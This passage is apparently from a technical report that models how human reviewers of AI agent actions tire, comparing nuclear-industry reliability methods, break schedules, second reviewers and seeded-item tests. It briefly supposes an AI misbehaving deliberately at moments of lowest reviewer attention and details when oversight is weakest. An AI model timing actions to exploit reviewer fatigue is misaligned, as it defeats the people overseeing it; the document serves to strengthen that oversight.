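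The data behind HEART are better documented than those behind THERP. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, searched about 25,000 papers and abstracts for evidence on the 38 conditions. They kept the 180 papers that had at least ten people per condition, participants who resembled the working population, and usable counts of errors. They changed the factors for six conditions, but not the one for prolonged inactivity. This is weak support for that factor, because they also left factors unchanged when they found no new evidence.

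They did add a condition for time of day, and estimated that errors are about 2.4 times as likely around 3 a.m. as around 4 p.m. At that rate, a reviewer who misses 15% of problems in mid-afternoon would miss 36% in the middle of the night, a larger increase than HEART allows for eight hours of monotony.

### Fatigue in SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a simpler method, SPAR-H, to assess events at nuclear plants. As Boring and Blackman of Idaho National Laboratory explain, the analyst starts with a base error rate for either mental tasks or physical actions and multiplies it by values for eight factors. The base rates are 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action. Many of the original multipliers came from THERP's tables.

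Fatigue comes under the factor called fitness for duty, which has three main levels. The multiplier is 1 for a fit person and 5 for a person with degraded fitness, and an unfit person is treated as certain to fail. The SPAR-H manual gives fatigue from long duty hours as an example of degraded fitness, along with illness and drowsiness from cold medicine. It does not set the number of hours after which fitness becomes degraded. An analyst would probably call the reviewer fit after two hours, which leaves the miss probability at 15%, and might call her fitness degraded after eight, which raises it to 75%.

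Multiplying a base of 15% by 5 stretches the method, since the analyst normally starts from 1% or less. SPAR-H has a correction for cases in which three or more factors are unfavourable:

adjusted probability = (base × m) / (base × (m − 1) + 1)

where m is the product of the multipliers. This has the same effect as multiplying the odds of an error instead of its probability, so the result can never exceed 100%. With a base of 15% and m of 5, it gives 47%.

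Griffith (2013), in *Inclusion of Fatigue Effects in Human Reliability Analysis*, argued that existing methods did not quantify the effects of fatigue and mostly took their multipliers from expert opinion. She developed a way to derive multipliers from sleep deprivation experiments, and asked whether fatigue is important enough to be a separate factor.

It is one in the NRC's newest method of the four, which NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* sets out in a 2022 manual. The manual defines mental fatigue partly as a loss of vigilance. It separates five ways to fail at a task: failing to detect something, to understand it, to decide what to do, to carry out the action, or to coordinate with other teams. The probability of each kind of failure is

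base × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / Re

where each w is the weight of one condition and Re is a recovery factor, which is 1 unless the analyst has reason to think people will notice and correct the error. Two of the weights for mental fatigue concern time:

| Condition | Weight for detection | Weight for understanding |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 minutes of demanding mental work that needs continuous attention | 2.5 | 1.15 |
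| More than four hours of demanding mental work | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the reviewer's misses are failures to detect, her miss rate rises to 37.5% after two hours and to 15% × (1 + 1.5 + 0.5), or 45%, after eight. If they are failures to understand, because she reads the bad command but does not realise that it is dangerous, the rate rises to only 17% after two hours and 25% after eight. Sleep deprivation has a weight of 2 for detection, which would raise the 45% figure to 60%.

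Of the four methods, only IDHEAS-ECA distinguishes continuous work from hours on duty. A reviewer who has just had a break in her eighth hour has not yet done 30 minutes of continuous work, so the analyst could drop the first weight, which would lower her estimated miss rate from 45% to 22.5%. But the weights change in steps, so the same reviewer's estimated miss rate would jump from 15% after 29 minutes to 37.5% after 31. In laboratory experiments, by contrast, at least half of the loss comes in the first 15 minutes.

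Each weight is the ratio of the error rate under a condition to the error rate without it. NRC staff collected the error rates in a database from an extensive literature review. Where studies showed that a condition worsens performance but gave no usable error rates, the staff entered 1.1 or 1.2 as a placeholder. The detection weights for fatigue are not placeholders, but they are single numbers with no range of uncertainty, and the staff filled some gaps in the data by interpolation and judgement. They also warn that adding the weights may misjudge the effect of conditions that interact. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.5, instead of adding the amounts by which they exceed 1, would give the reviewer a miss probability of 56% after eight hours. The NRC has funded the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) to evaluate the basis for this part of the formula.

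### One reviewer, many answers

The table shows the reviewer's miss probability if she works without a break and the conditions apply in full.

| Method | Condition the analyst chooses | After 2 hours | After 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| THERP | Very low task load | 30% | 30% |
| HEART | Prolonged inactivity or repetitive, undemanding work | 18% | 22% to 24% |
| SPAR-H | Fit after two hours, degraded after eight | 15% | 75% |
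| IDHEAS-ECA, failure to detect | Continuous attention, then also long hours | 38% | 45% |
| IDHEAS-ECA, failure to understand | Continuous attention, then also long hours | 17% | 25% |

Much of the disagreement arises because the conditions in THERP and HEART are for work that demands too little, while the IDHEAS-ECA weights are for work that demands a lot. An analyst therefore has to decide whether review is dull or demanding before choosing a multiplier, and psychologists still disagree about which it is.

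In the laboratory curves, misses rose to between 1.5 and 1.75 times their starting value within two hours, which would raise this reviewer's miss rate from 15% to between 23% and 26%. By this standard, HEART's estimate of 18% is too low, though it rises to 25% if the analyst also counts the work as fully boring. THERP's estimate is somewhat too high, and the IDHEAS-ECA estimate for detection is much too high.

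The English mammogram readers showed no measurable rise in misses. If the reviewer's hit rate of 85% changed in the same proportion as the number of cancers they found, she would miss 17% of problems (interval 14% to 21%) after about 35 minutes, the time needed to read 60 women's mammograms at the median reading time. In the laboratory, nearly all of the loss has happened by then, so the two findings conflict. HEART and the IDHEAS-ECA estimate for understanding both give about 17%, which fits the mammogram readers. None of the methods gives the laboratory result.

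The conflict is less clear after two hours, or about 200 women. The best estimate is then 22%, but the interval runs from 12% to 33%, which includes the laboratory figures. The comparison also relies on the researchers' model, which assumes that detection changes by the same proportion with each successive woman, so it might not properly capture a quick early drop that then levelled off. Neither body of evidence covers eight hours of continuous work, so neither can be used to check the last column of the table.

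### Why one multiplier cannot fit

A multiplier that fits one reviewer is usually wrong for another who starts from a different miss probability, even if both change in the same way. The next table shows three reviewers with different starting miss probabilities. In the third column, the reviewer's cut-off for reporting a problem rises by 0.5 standard deviations. In the fourth, she lapses on 10% of items and judges the rest as well as before.

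| Reviewer | Misses when fresh | Misses with a stricter cut-off | Misses with lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with obvious problems | 1% | 3.4% (3.4 times) | 10.9% (11 times) |
| The reviewer above | 15% | 30% (2 times) | 23.5% (1.6 times) |
| Tester approving an AI agent's commands | 83% | 93% (1.1 times) | 85% (1.02 times) |

The first reviewer's misses rise elevenfold because she had almost none to begin with, while the third reviewer's barely change because she already caught very little. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' misses rose from 83% to 95%, a multiplier of only 1.14. Multiplying their 83% by the IDHEAS-ECA weight of 2.5 gives an impossible 207%. No multiplier can describe the rise in misses among observers in the 1973 experiment on sleep loss, because their misses started at zero.

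The multiplier also depends on the work. Meuter and Lacherez found that airport screeners' hit rate fell with time on task only at a fast pace. Screeners doing the same job for the same time would therefore need a multiplier of about 1 when the airport is quiet and, by one account, about 2 when it is busy. The radiologists who watched CT scans scroll past at a fixed speed would need a multiplier of about 4, far more than the mammogram readers, who set their own pace.

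The methods were not designed for such cases. A typical analysis concerns a control-room crew that has to notice an alarm, follow a procedure and start a pump before the reactor overheats. The crew members check each other's work, and the event may take less than an hour. The NRC assumes this checking when it sets the lowest base probability for a failure to detect at 1 in 10,000. Multiplying such a low probability by 2 or 5 keeps it far below 100%. The base probability is 5% for a task in which no alarm or instruction points to the problem, and 10% for one in which detection depends entirely on the person's experience. Reviewing an AI system's output is closer to these tasks, for which the multipliers work worst. The weight for having no effective peer checking is 10, which would give our reviewer a failure probability of 150%.

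The NRC intends IDHEAS-ECA for safety assessments of any engineered system in which people have a role, and Bell and Williams say that HEART can be used in any industry. The formulas can be applied to any task, though not necessarily well. NRC staff say that new applications, such as cybersecurity, may need a more detailed model. They also say that a 2019 workshop, in which six analysts used the IDHEAS-ECA software, neither verified nor validated the method.

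One part of the IDHEAS-ECA formula does suit a person who watches an AI agent live. The analyst calculates the probability that the person needs more time than the situation allows, and combines it with the probability that the person makes an error even with enough time. If a watcher has a 15% chance of missing a bad action and a 20% chance of being too slow to stop it, the combined chance of failure is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 32%. If the agent has to wait for a reviewer's approval, the chance of being too slow is close to zero. Breaks might lower the chance of a miss, but making the agent wait would do more to lower the chance of being too slow.

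Some researchers are trying to make the multipliers change over time. Park, Boring and Ulrich describe part of a framework called HUNTER, which recalculates factors such as SPAR-H's fitness for duty as a simulated event unfolds. The framework could represent a gradual decline and a recovery after a break, but someone would have to supply the shape of the curve, which nobody has measured for AI review.

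Even a well-chosen curve for misses would leave out false alarms, and none of the four fatigue adjustments has a separate term for them. Such a curve could not represent the clearest change in the English mammogram readers, which was the fall in their recall rate.

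## Estimating the miss rate of an AI review shift

Since no established method supplies a curve for AI review, an organisation has to build its own. A simple one needs three numbers: the miss probability of a fresh reviewer (p0), the level that misses approach if the reviewer never stops (p1), and a time constant in minutes (τ, or tau) that sets how quickly they get there. After t minutes of continuous work, the miss probability is

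p(t) = p0 + (p1 − p0) × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

At the start of a block, the last bracket is zero, so the miss rate is p0. The miss rate reaches 63% of its eventual increase after τ minutes and 95% after 3τ minutes. Misses therefore rise quickly at first and then level off, as they did in the classic experiments.

The worked example in this section uses p0 = 15%, p1 = 30% and τ = 20 minutes. These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for people who review AI systems. The mildest of the classic laboratory curves starts at a 15% miss rate, and a rise of 15 points is in the middle of the laboratory range of 10 to 20 points.

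With a τ of 20 minutes, half of the loss occurs in the first 14 minutes and 83% in the first 35. Teichner found that the loss for static signals was essentially complete in about 35 minutes, which suggests a τ closer to 12 minutes. Train drivers' errors rose for 90 minutes before levelling off, which suggests a τ of about 30 minutes.

### The average over a block

If problems are equally likely to turn up at any minute, the share that a reviewer misses is the average of the curve over the block. The average of e^(−t/τ) over a block of B minutes is (τ/B) × (1 − e^(−B/τ)), so

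average misses = p1 − (p1 − p0) × (τ/B) × (1 − e^(−B/τ))

For a 20-minute block in the example, τ/B is 1 and 1 − e^(−1) is 0.632, so the average miss rate is 30% − 15% × 0.632, or 20.5%. The table gives the average for three block lengths, assuming that each break restores the reviewer completely.

| τ | 20-minute blocks | 60-minute blocks | Four hours without a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 22.7% | 27.0% | 29.3% |
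| 20 minutes | 20.5% | 25.2% | 28.8% |
| 30 minutes | 19.1% | 23.5% | 28.1% |

Breaks help less when the decline is faster, because more of the drop happens before even an early break. But uncertainty about τ changes the averages by less than four points, and uncertainty about p0 matters much more.

Anthropic's testers, for example, missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 95% after 50 prompts. If time on task caused the increase and τ was 20 minutes, they would miss an average of 94% over four hours without a break and 87% in 20-minute blocks separated by breaks. With breaks, they would catch about twice as many dangerous commands but still approve seven out of eight.

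### Breaks that restore part of the loss

Let R be the share of the loss that a break restores. If a reviewer ends a block with miss probability p_end, the next block starts at

p_start = p_end − R × (p_end − p0)

and misses climb towards p1 again from there. If breaks restore half of the loss in the example, the first 20-minute block runs from 15% to 24.5%, and the reviewer returns from the break at 19.7%. The second block averages 23.5% and the third 24.1%. Later blocks settle at an average of 24.2%, each starting at 20.8% and ending at 26.6%. A modeller can go straight to this settled pattern. With E = e^(−B/τ), the share of the full loss that remains at the start of each block is

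(1 − R) × (1 − E) / (1 − (1 − R) × E)

If a break restores half of the performance lost during a block, 20-minute blocks keep a little over half of their advantage over a four-hour stretch. The experiments on rest support a recovery of 80% to 100% for breaks of 10 to 30 minutes, and a recovery of 80% gives an average miss rate of 21.8%.

The English mammogram readers did not recover fully after breaks, at least in their willingness to recall women. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that readers correctly cleared 95.3% of healthy women in the first 30 cases of a working day and 96.5% late in a long session. After a break of 20 minutes or more, they cleared 95.7% in the first 30 cases, so breaks returned them about two thirds of the way to their starting level. That average includes sessions that began after a night away, so a short break probably did less. Reading times also recovered only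 partly. An organisation that assumes its reviewers recover fully after breaks should therefore check that they do.

### Hours after the ninth

Injury records suggest that an hour worked after the ninth has 1.2 to 3 times the injury risk of an early hour, with a central estimate of 2.4. For missed signals, the ratio could also be 1, meaning no extra risk. Multiplying a miss probability by 2.4 can push it above 100%, so it is safer to multiply the odds (the probability of a miss divided by the probability of a hit), as SPAR-H's correction formula does.

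Injuries are so rare that multiplying their odds gives nearly the same result as multiplying their probability, so using the injury ratio this way does not distort it.

The reviewer whose miss rate averages 20.5% in 20-minute blocks would miss about 38% in the tenth hour with the central multiplier, 24% with a multiplier of 1.2 and 44% with a multiplier of 3. Over a 12-hour shift, the miss rate would average about 25% with the central multiplier. Adding three hours to a nine-hour shift would then raise the average miss rate about as much as lengthening every block from 20 minutes to an hour.

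### Two other curves

Two simulations from 2026 assume different shapes for the decline. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a system called FALCON to decide, for each image in a series, whether an AI classifier should label it or pass it to a person. Each image that goes to the person adds one unit of workload, and images that the classifier handles add none. The simulated person improves during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

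accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k × (n − c)))

where n is the number of images the person has judged, c is the point at which accuracy falls fastest, and k sets how steep the fall is. For images of colon tissue, which come in series of 100, the person starts at 80% to 90% accuracy, peaks at 90% to 100% within the first ten images, and falls fastest somewhere between the 25th and the 50th. The floor is 60% to 70%.

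*Oversight Has a Capacity*, by Emre Turan, models a reviewer who approves an AI agent's actions. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. Each review beyond that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until the chance reaches 20%.

The next table compares the three curves. It uses a rate of two items a minute to convert the worked example's minutes to items, the midpoint of each FALCON range for colon images, and a value of 25 for Turan's capacity.

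| Items reviewed so far | Misses in the worked example | Errors in FALCON's curve | Misses in the capacity model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 15% | 0% |
| 10 | 18% | 8% | 0% |
| 25 | 22% | 13% | 0% |
| 50 | 26% | 27% | 50% |
| 100 | 29% | 35% | 80% |

The curves lead to different advice on breaks. In the worked example, shortening the block always helps. FALCON's curve has no recovery within a session, but if we assume that each break returns the person to the start of the curve, errors would average 12.9% with blocks of 5 images, 10.0% with blocks of 20, and 23.8% with a single block of 100. Very short blocks do worse than moderate ones because the person keeps repeating the warm-up. In the capacity model, a break has no effect until the reviewer is close to capacity.

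Turan used the capacity model to ask how many actions an automatic guard should send to the reviewer. He took 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, two thirds of which he had labeled risky, and had the guard send those with the highest risk scores. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions and let 42% of the risky ones through. Sending every action let 57% of the risky ones through, because the reviewer was exhausted for much of the series. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72% and let 22% through, compared with 39% when the guard sent everything.

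As Turan acknowledges, this follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. It also depends on the reviewer never resting, so the simulation supports breaks as much as it supports fewer requests. If a break before the 25th review reset the count, the simulated reviewer would never make a mistake, and sending every action would be the best policy.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Turan fitted their curves to reviewers. Zhang and colleagues compared theirs with a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which the hit rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, with no warm-up. Misses therefore rose from 22% to 34%, about the same proportional increase as in the classic laboratory curves. Zhang and colleagues note that performance often declines exponentially on simple vigilance tasks, like the curve in the worked example, while more complex tasks tend to produce an S-shaped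 curve. Approving one-line commands may therefore follow an exponential curve, and reading long transcripts an S-shaped one, but only data from reviewers could confirm either.

### Minutes when nobody is reviewing

A break also removes the reviewer. Whether that matters depends on what happens to the items that arrive in the meantime, so the estimate has to include coverage:

share of problems caught = coverage × (1 − average misses)

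A reviewer who works for 20 minutes and then rests for ten is reviewing two thirds of the time. If items pass through unreviewed during the breaks, the share of problems caught is 2/3 × 79.5%, or 53%, compared with 71% without breaks. If the items wait for the reviewer, or a colleague takes over, the breaks raise the share caught from 71% to 79.5%.

| Schedule | Caught if items pass unreviewed during breaks | Caught if items wait or a colleague takes over |
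|---|---|---|
| Four hours without a break | 71% | 71% |
| 60 minutes on, 10 off | 64% | 75% |
| 20 minutes on, 10 off | 53% | 79.5% |
| 20 minutes on, 2 off, half recovery | 69% | 76% |

If items pass unreviewed during breaks, a break is worth taking only if it improves detection enough to make up for the lost coverage. In the example, the reviewer would have to be present at least 71.25/79.5, or about 90%, of the time. That allows a break of at most 2.3 minutes after each 20-minute block, and only if the reviewer recovers fully in that time.

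Covering breaks of ten minutes in every 30 costs money, because it takes three people to keep two posts occupied. If the items wait instead, the reviewer has to handle each one in two thirds of the usual time or fall behind, and hurrying could cancel the benefit of the rest. Letting items wait works when an agent stops for approval, but not when a person watches the agent live, unless the agent also pauses during breaks.

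Manufacturing researchers have faced the same trade-off. *A model for break scheduling assessment in manufacturing systems* describes SHERPA, a simulator in which the chance of an error varies over a shift and falls after a rest. It weighs the cost of faulty products and repairs against the production lost during breaks. Faster work after a break may make up for part of the lost time. The paper cites a 2004 study by Balci and Aghazadeh in which people did data entry and mental tasks on several schedules. Data entry performance was 18% higher with very short breaks between 15-minute stretches of work than with five minutes' rest every half hour, and 24% higher than with ten minutes' rest every hour. Reviewers may gain less, because typing strains the hands as well as the attention.

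Coverage can also be low for reasons unrelated to breaks, such as settings that let an agent skip approval. If only half of an agent's actions reach the reviewer, covered breaks every 20 minutes would raise the share of all problems caught from 36% to 40%. Sending 60% of the actions to a reviewer who takes no breaks would raise it to 43%, assuming the extra actions contain problems as often as the rest. An organisation in this position should probably fix the settings first.

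### If detection does not decline

If the reviewer's miss rate stays at 15% however long she works, she catches 85% of the problems in the items she reviews, and breaks don't improve her detection. If items pass unreviewed while she rests, working 20 minutes and resting ten reduces the share of all problems caught from 85% to 57%.

The miss rate could plausibly stay flat as time on task increases when reviewers set their own pace. The English mammogram data showed no measurable drop in cancer detection over 200 women, and the airport field study found no difference between sessions of about 20 minutes and sessions that averaged 35.

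In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) looked for realistic examples of people whose accuracy changes among 2,571 crowd workers, who had each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. Only 18 workers (0.7%) were more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half of the session than in the first. Half of those 18 had also failed attention checks.

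Mou and colleagues also built a simulated radiologist from a study of 117,402 reports by trainees, whose work changed over each day and across the week. When scaled to a realistic range of accuracy, these changes were too small to affect when their system should rely on the radiologist, so they enlarged them to give their method something to track.

These results suggest that judging a long series of items does not normally lead to a steep decline, although sorting photographs differs from looking for rare problems, and a threshold of ten points would not detect a loss of five. Zhang and colleagues found that allowing for fatigue helps little when people hardly tire. FALCON's score, which averages accuracy over different divisions of the work between person and machine, was 5.0 points higher than the best rival's when the simulated people tired quickly and 0.8 points higher when they hardly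 tired.

### Adding false alarms

If a reviewer's sensitivity (d′) stays constant and only the criterion changes, signal detection theory gives the false-alarm rate for each miss rate. With a d′ of 2.5, a reviewer who misses 15% of problems has a criterion of 1.46 and flags 7.2% of harmless items. For misses to reach 30%, the criterion has to rise to 1.98, which lowers the false-alarm rate to 2.4%.

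Averaged over the shift, the reviewer flags about 4.8% of harmless items when working in 20-minute blocks and about 2.7% when working without breaks. If 20 of 1,000 items are problems, a reviewer who takes breaks would catch between one and two more of them and raise about 20 more false alarms. Whether the breaks are worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does compared with the effort of a recheck.

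If lapses cause the decline instead, false alarms fall much less. Lapsing on about 18% of items raises the miss rate from 15% to 30% but lowers the false-alarm rate only from 7.2% to 5.9%.

### A second reviewer

When two people review every item, a problem gets through only if both miss it. If both work in 60-minute blocks and their errors are independent, the joint miss rate is about 0.252 × 0.252, or 6.4%. If they start and stop together, both are at their worst at the same moments, and the joint rate is the average of p(t)² over the block, or 6.5%. If they start half an hour apart, one is fresh while the other is halfway through a block, and the rate is 6.3%.

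Shared causes of error matter much more than the timetable. Suppose that one problem in ten is invisible to both reviewers, for example because the approval prompt shows only the name of a script. If each reviewer still misses 25.2% of all problems, each misses about 17% of the visible ones. Both reviewers then miss the same problem 10% plus 90% of 0.17², or 12.6%, of the time, about twice the figure for independent reviewers. Showing both of them the script would help more than any change to their breaks. A second reviewer who can see the first reviewer's approval may also trust it, which is another shared cause of error.

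### Problems that arrive at the wrong time

The block averages are based on the assumption that problems are spread evenly over the reviewer's time, which may be wrong. An agent may leave its riskiest step, such as changing a live system, to the end of a long task, and teams may hurry to release software just before the end of the day. An AI system that misbehaves on purpose might also do so when the reviewer is least likely to notice.

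In these cases the organisation should use the miss probability at the end of the block, which is 24.5% for a 20-minute block, 29.3% for an hour and 30% for four hours. Using the end-of-block figure makes the timing of a second reviewer slightly more important. If two people finish hour-long blocks together, both miss a problem at that moment 8.6% of the time, compared with 7.8% if the second is only halfway through.

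Even if breaks restore reviewers fully, 20-minute blocks beat four hours without a break by only 5.5 points at the worst moment, the end of the block, compared with about eight points on average. Over four hours without a break, the miss rate at the worst moment is nearly the same as the average.

### Measuring the curve with seeded items

An organisation can replace the illustrative numbers with its own by using seeded items and recording how long the reviewer has been working when each one appears. Seeded items need to be harmless even if a reviewer approves them. Anthropic did this by replacing a real command with a dangerous one inside a test environment.

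The number needed depends on the difference the organisation wants to detect. To compare miss rates p_a and p_b, each period needs about

n = [1.96 × √(2q(1 − q)) + 0.84 × √(p_a(1 − p_a) + p_b(1 − p_b))]² / (p_b − p_a)²

seeded items, where q is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Telling 15% misses from 25% takes about 250 seeded items in each period. Telling 15% from 20% takes about 900, and 15% from 17% takes about 5,300. A test with 250 items in each period would miss a true rise from 15% to 20% about two times in three, so finding no difference would not show that the curve is flat.

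The periods also have to be short enough to show the decline, as Teichner warned. In the example, misses rise from 15% to 29% over an hour, but the first 20 minutes average 20.5% and the last 20 average 28.7%. Detecting that eight-point difference takes about 430 seeded items in each period.

Suppose ten reviewers each work four one-hour blocks a day at two items a minute, and 2% of items are seeded. Each 20-minute period in a block then holds 0.8 seeded items on average, and the group reviews 32 a day in each period. The comparison would take about 14 working days. Five-minute periods would show in more detail how the miss rate changes during a block, but each would collect seeded items at a quarter of the rate.

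How the organisation arranges the test affects what the results mean:

- Seeded items should appear at random points in the block, so that reviewers can't learn when to expect them.
- The organisation should set the length of each block at random, say between 20 and 60 minutes. If reviewers choose, the late figures will come mostly from people who still felt alert. Anyone who needs to stop early should be able to, and the record should show it.
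- Each reviewer's early results need comparing with the same reviewer's late results, because people differ a good deal in how much they miss.
- The records should include hours on duty and time of day as well as minutes since the last break. Comparing the first minutes after a break with the first minutes of the shift gives an estimate of R.

### What seeding changes

Seeded test items make problems more common. If one real item in 1,000 is a problem, adding test problems equal to 2% of the real items makes problems about 20 times as common. Reviewers may learn this and become more willing to report problems. Airports want this effect from their projected images, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, but it is a drawback if the aim is to measure how many problems reviewers miss when there are no test items. The organisation should withhold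 feedback until the measurement is over, since feedback could also improve detection.

The usual sensitivity measure does not correct for the change in willingness to report. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, reanalysed an experiment in which 31 airport screeners inspected the same kinds of bags under two instructions, one to decide as usual and one to report more readily. A valid measure of ability should not change with the instruction, but both d′ and A′ fell when screeners reported more readily. A different measure stayed constant:

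d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z is Φ⁻¹, and s is the spread of harmless items divided by the spread of problems. Buser and colleagues put s at 0.65 for their screeners. In that experiment, Sterchi and colleagues set s to 0.6. Confidence ratings from another 124 screeners gave an estimate of 0.5, and Sterchi and colleagues recommend always calculating d_a with s = 0.5 alongside d′.

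An organisation can use the same relationship to estimate what reviewers would catch without the seeded items, if it knows how often they flag ordinary items before and during the test. Suppose reviewers flag 3% of harmless items before seeding starts and 10% afterwards, and catch 85% of the seeded problems. With s = 0.5, they would have caught only about 77% at their earlier level of caution, so the true miss rate is 23%, not 15%. Judged by d′, the reviewers would seem to have been better at telling good from bad before the test (2.6 against 2.3), although d_a is 2.1 in both cases. If the share of ordinary items that reviewers flag does not change when seeding starts, the correction is unnecessary.

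The value of s comes from X-ray images, and nobody has estimated it for AI output. An organisation could estimate it by asking reviewers to rate their confidence in each decision for a few weeks. It could also run the test at two seeding rates, such as 1% and 4%, and measure how much the miss rate changes.

### What to assume when nobody has measured

Until an organisation has its own data, it can plan its shifts twice, first assuming that the miss rate stays constant over the shift and then assuming a pessimistic rise. If both assumptions lead to the same schedule, staffing and use of second reviewers, it can go ahead. If they don't, it should measure how the miss rate changes over a shift before relying on either.

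For a pessimistic estimate, it is reasonable to multiply fresh reviewers' odds of a miss by four and apply the resulting miss rate to the whole shift, ignoring any benefit from breaks. A reviewer who misses 15% when fresh would then miss 41%. The odds of a miss rose by a factor of 1.9 to 2.5 in the three classic laboratory curves, 1.8 in the 1997 mammogram study, and 3.9 among Anthropic's testers. For a person who watches a live agent, a factor of six is safer, because the odds rose by roughly that much when CT scans scrolled past radiologists at a fixed speed. That factor would raise the same 15% miss rate to 51%. For anyone who works beyond nine hours, the odds should be multiplied by a further three.

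The rule gives too low an estimate for experts who rarely miss a problem when fresh. Multiplying the odds of a miss by four raises a 1% miss rate to about 4%, but lapses on a tenth of items would raise it to about 11%. The pessimistic case should therefore be at least 10%.

No multiplier can replace a measured miss rate for fresh reviewers. If an organisation has not tested its fresh reviewers and their job is to approve an agent's commands, the best available figure is the 95% miss rate of Anthropic's testers late in a session. For other review jobs, it should leave human review out of its safety estimate until it has planted test items and counted how many its reviewers miss.
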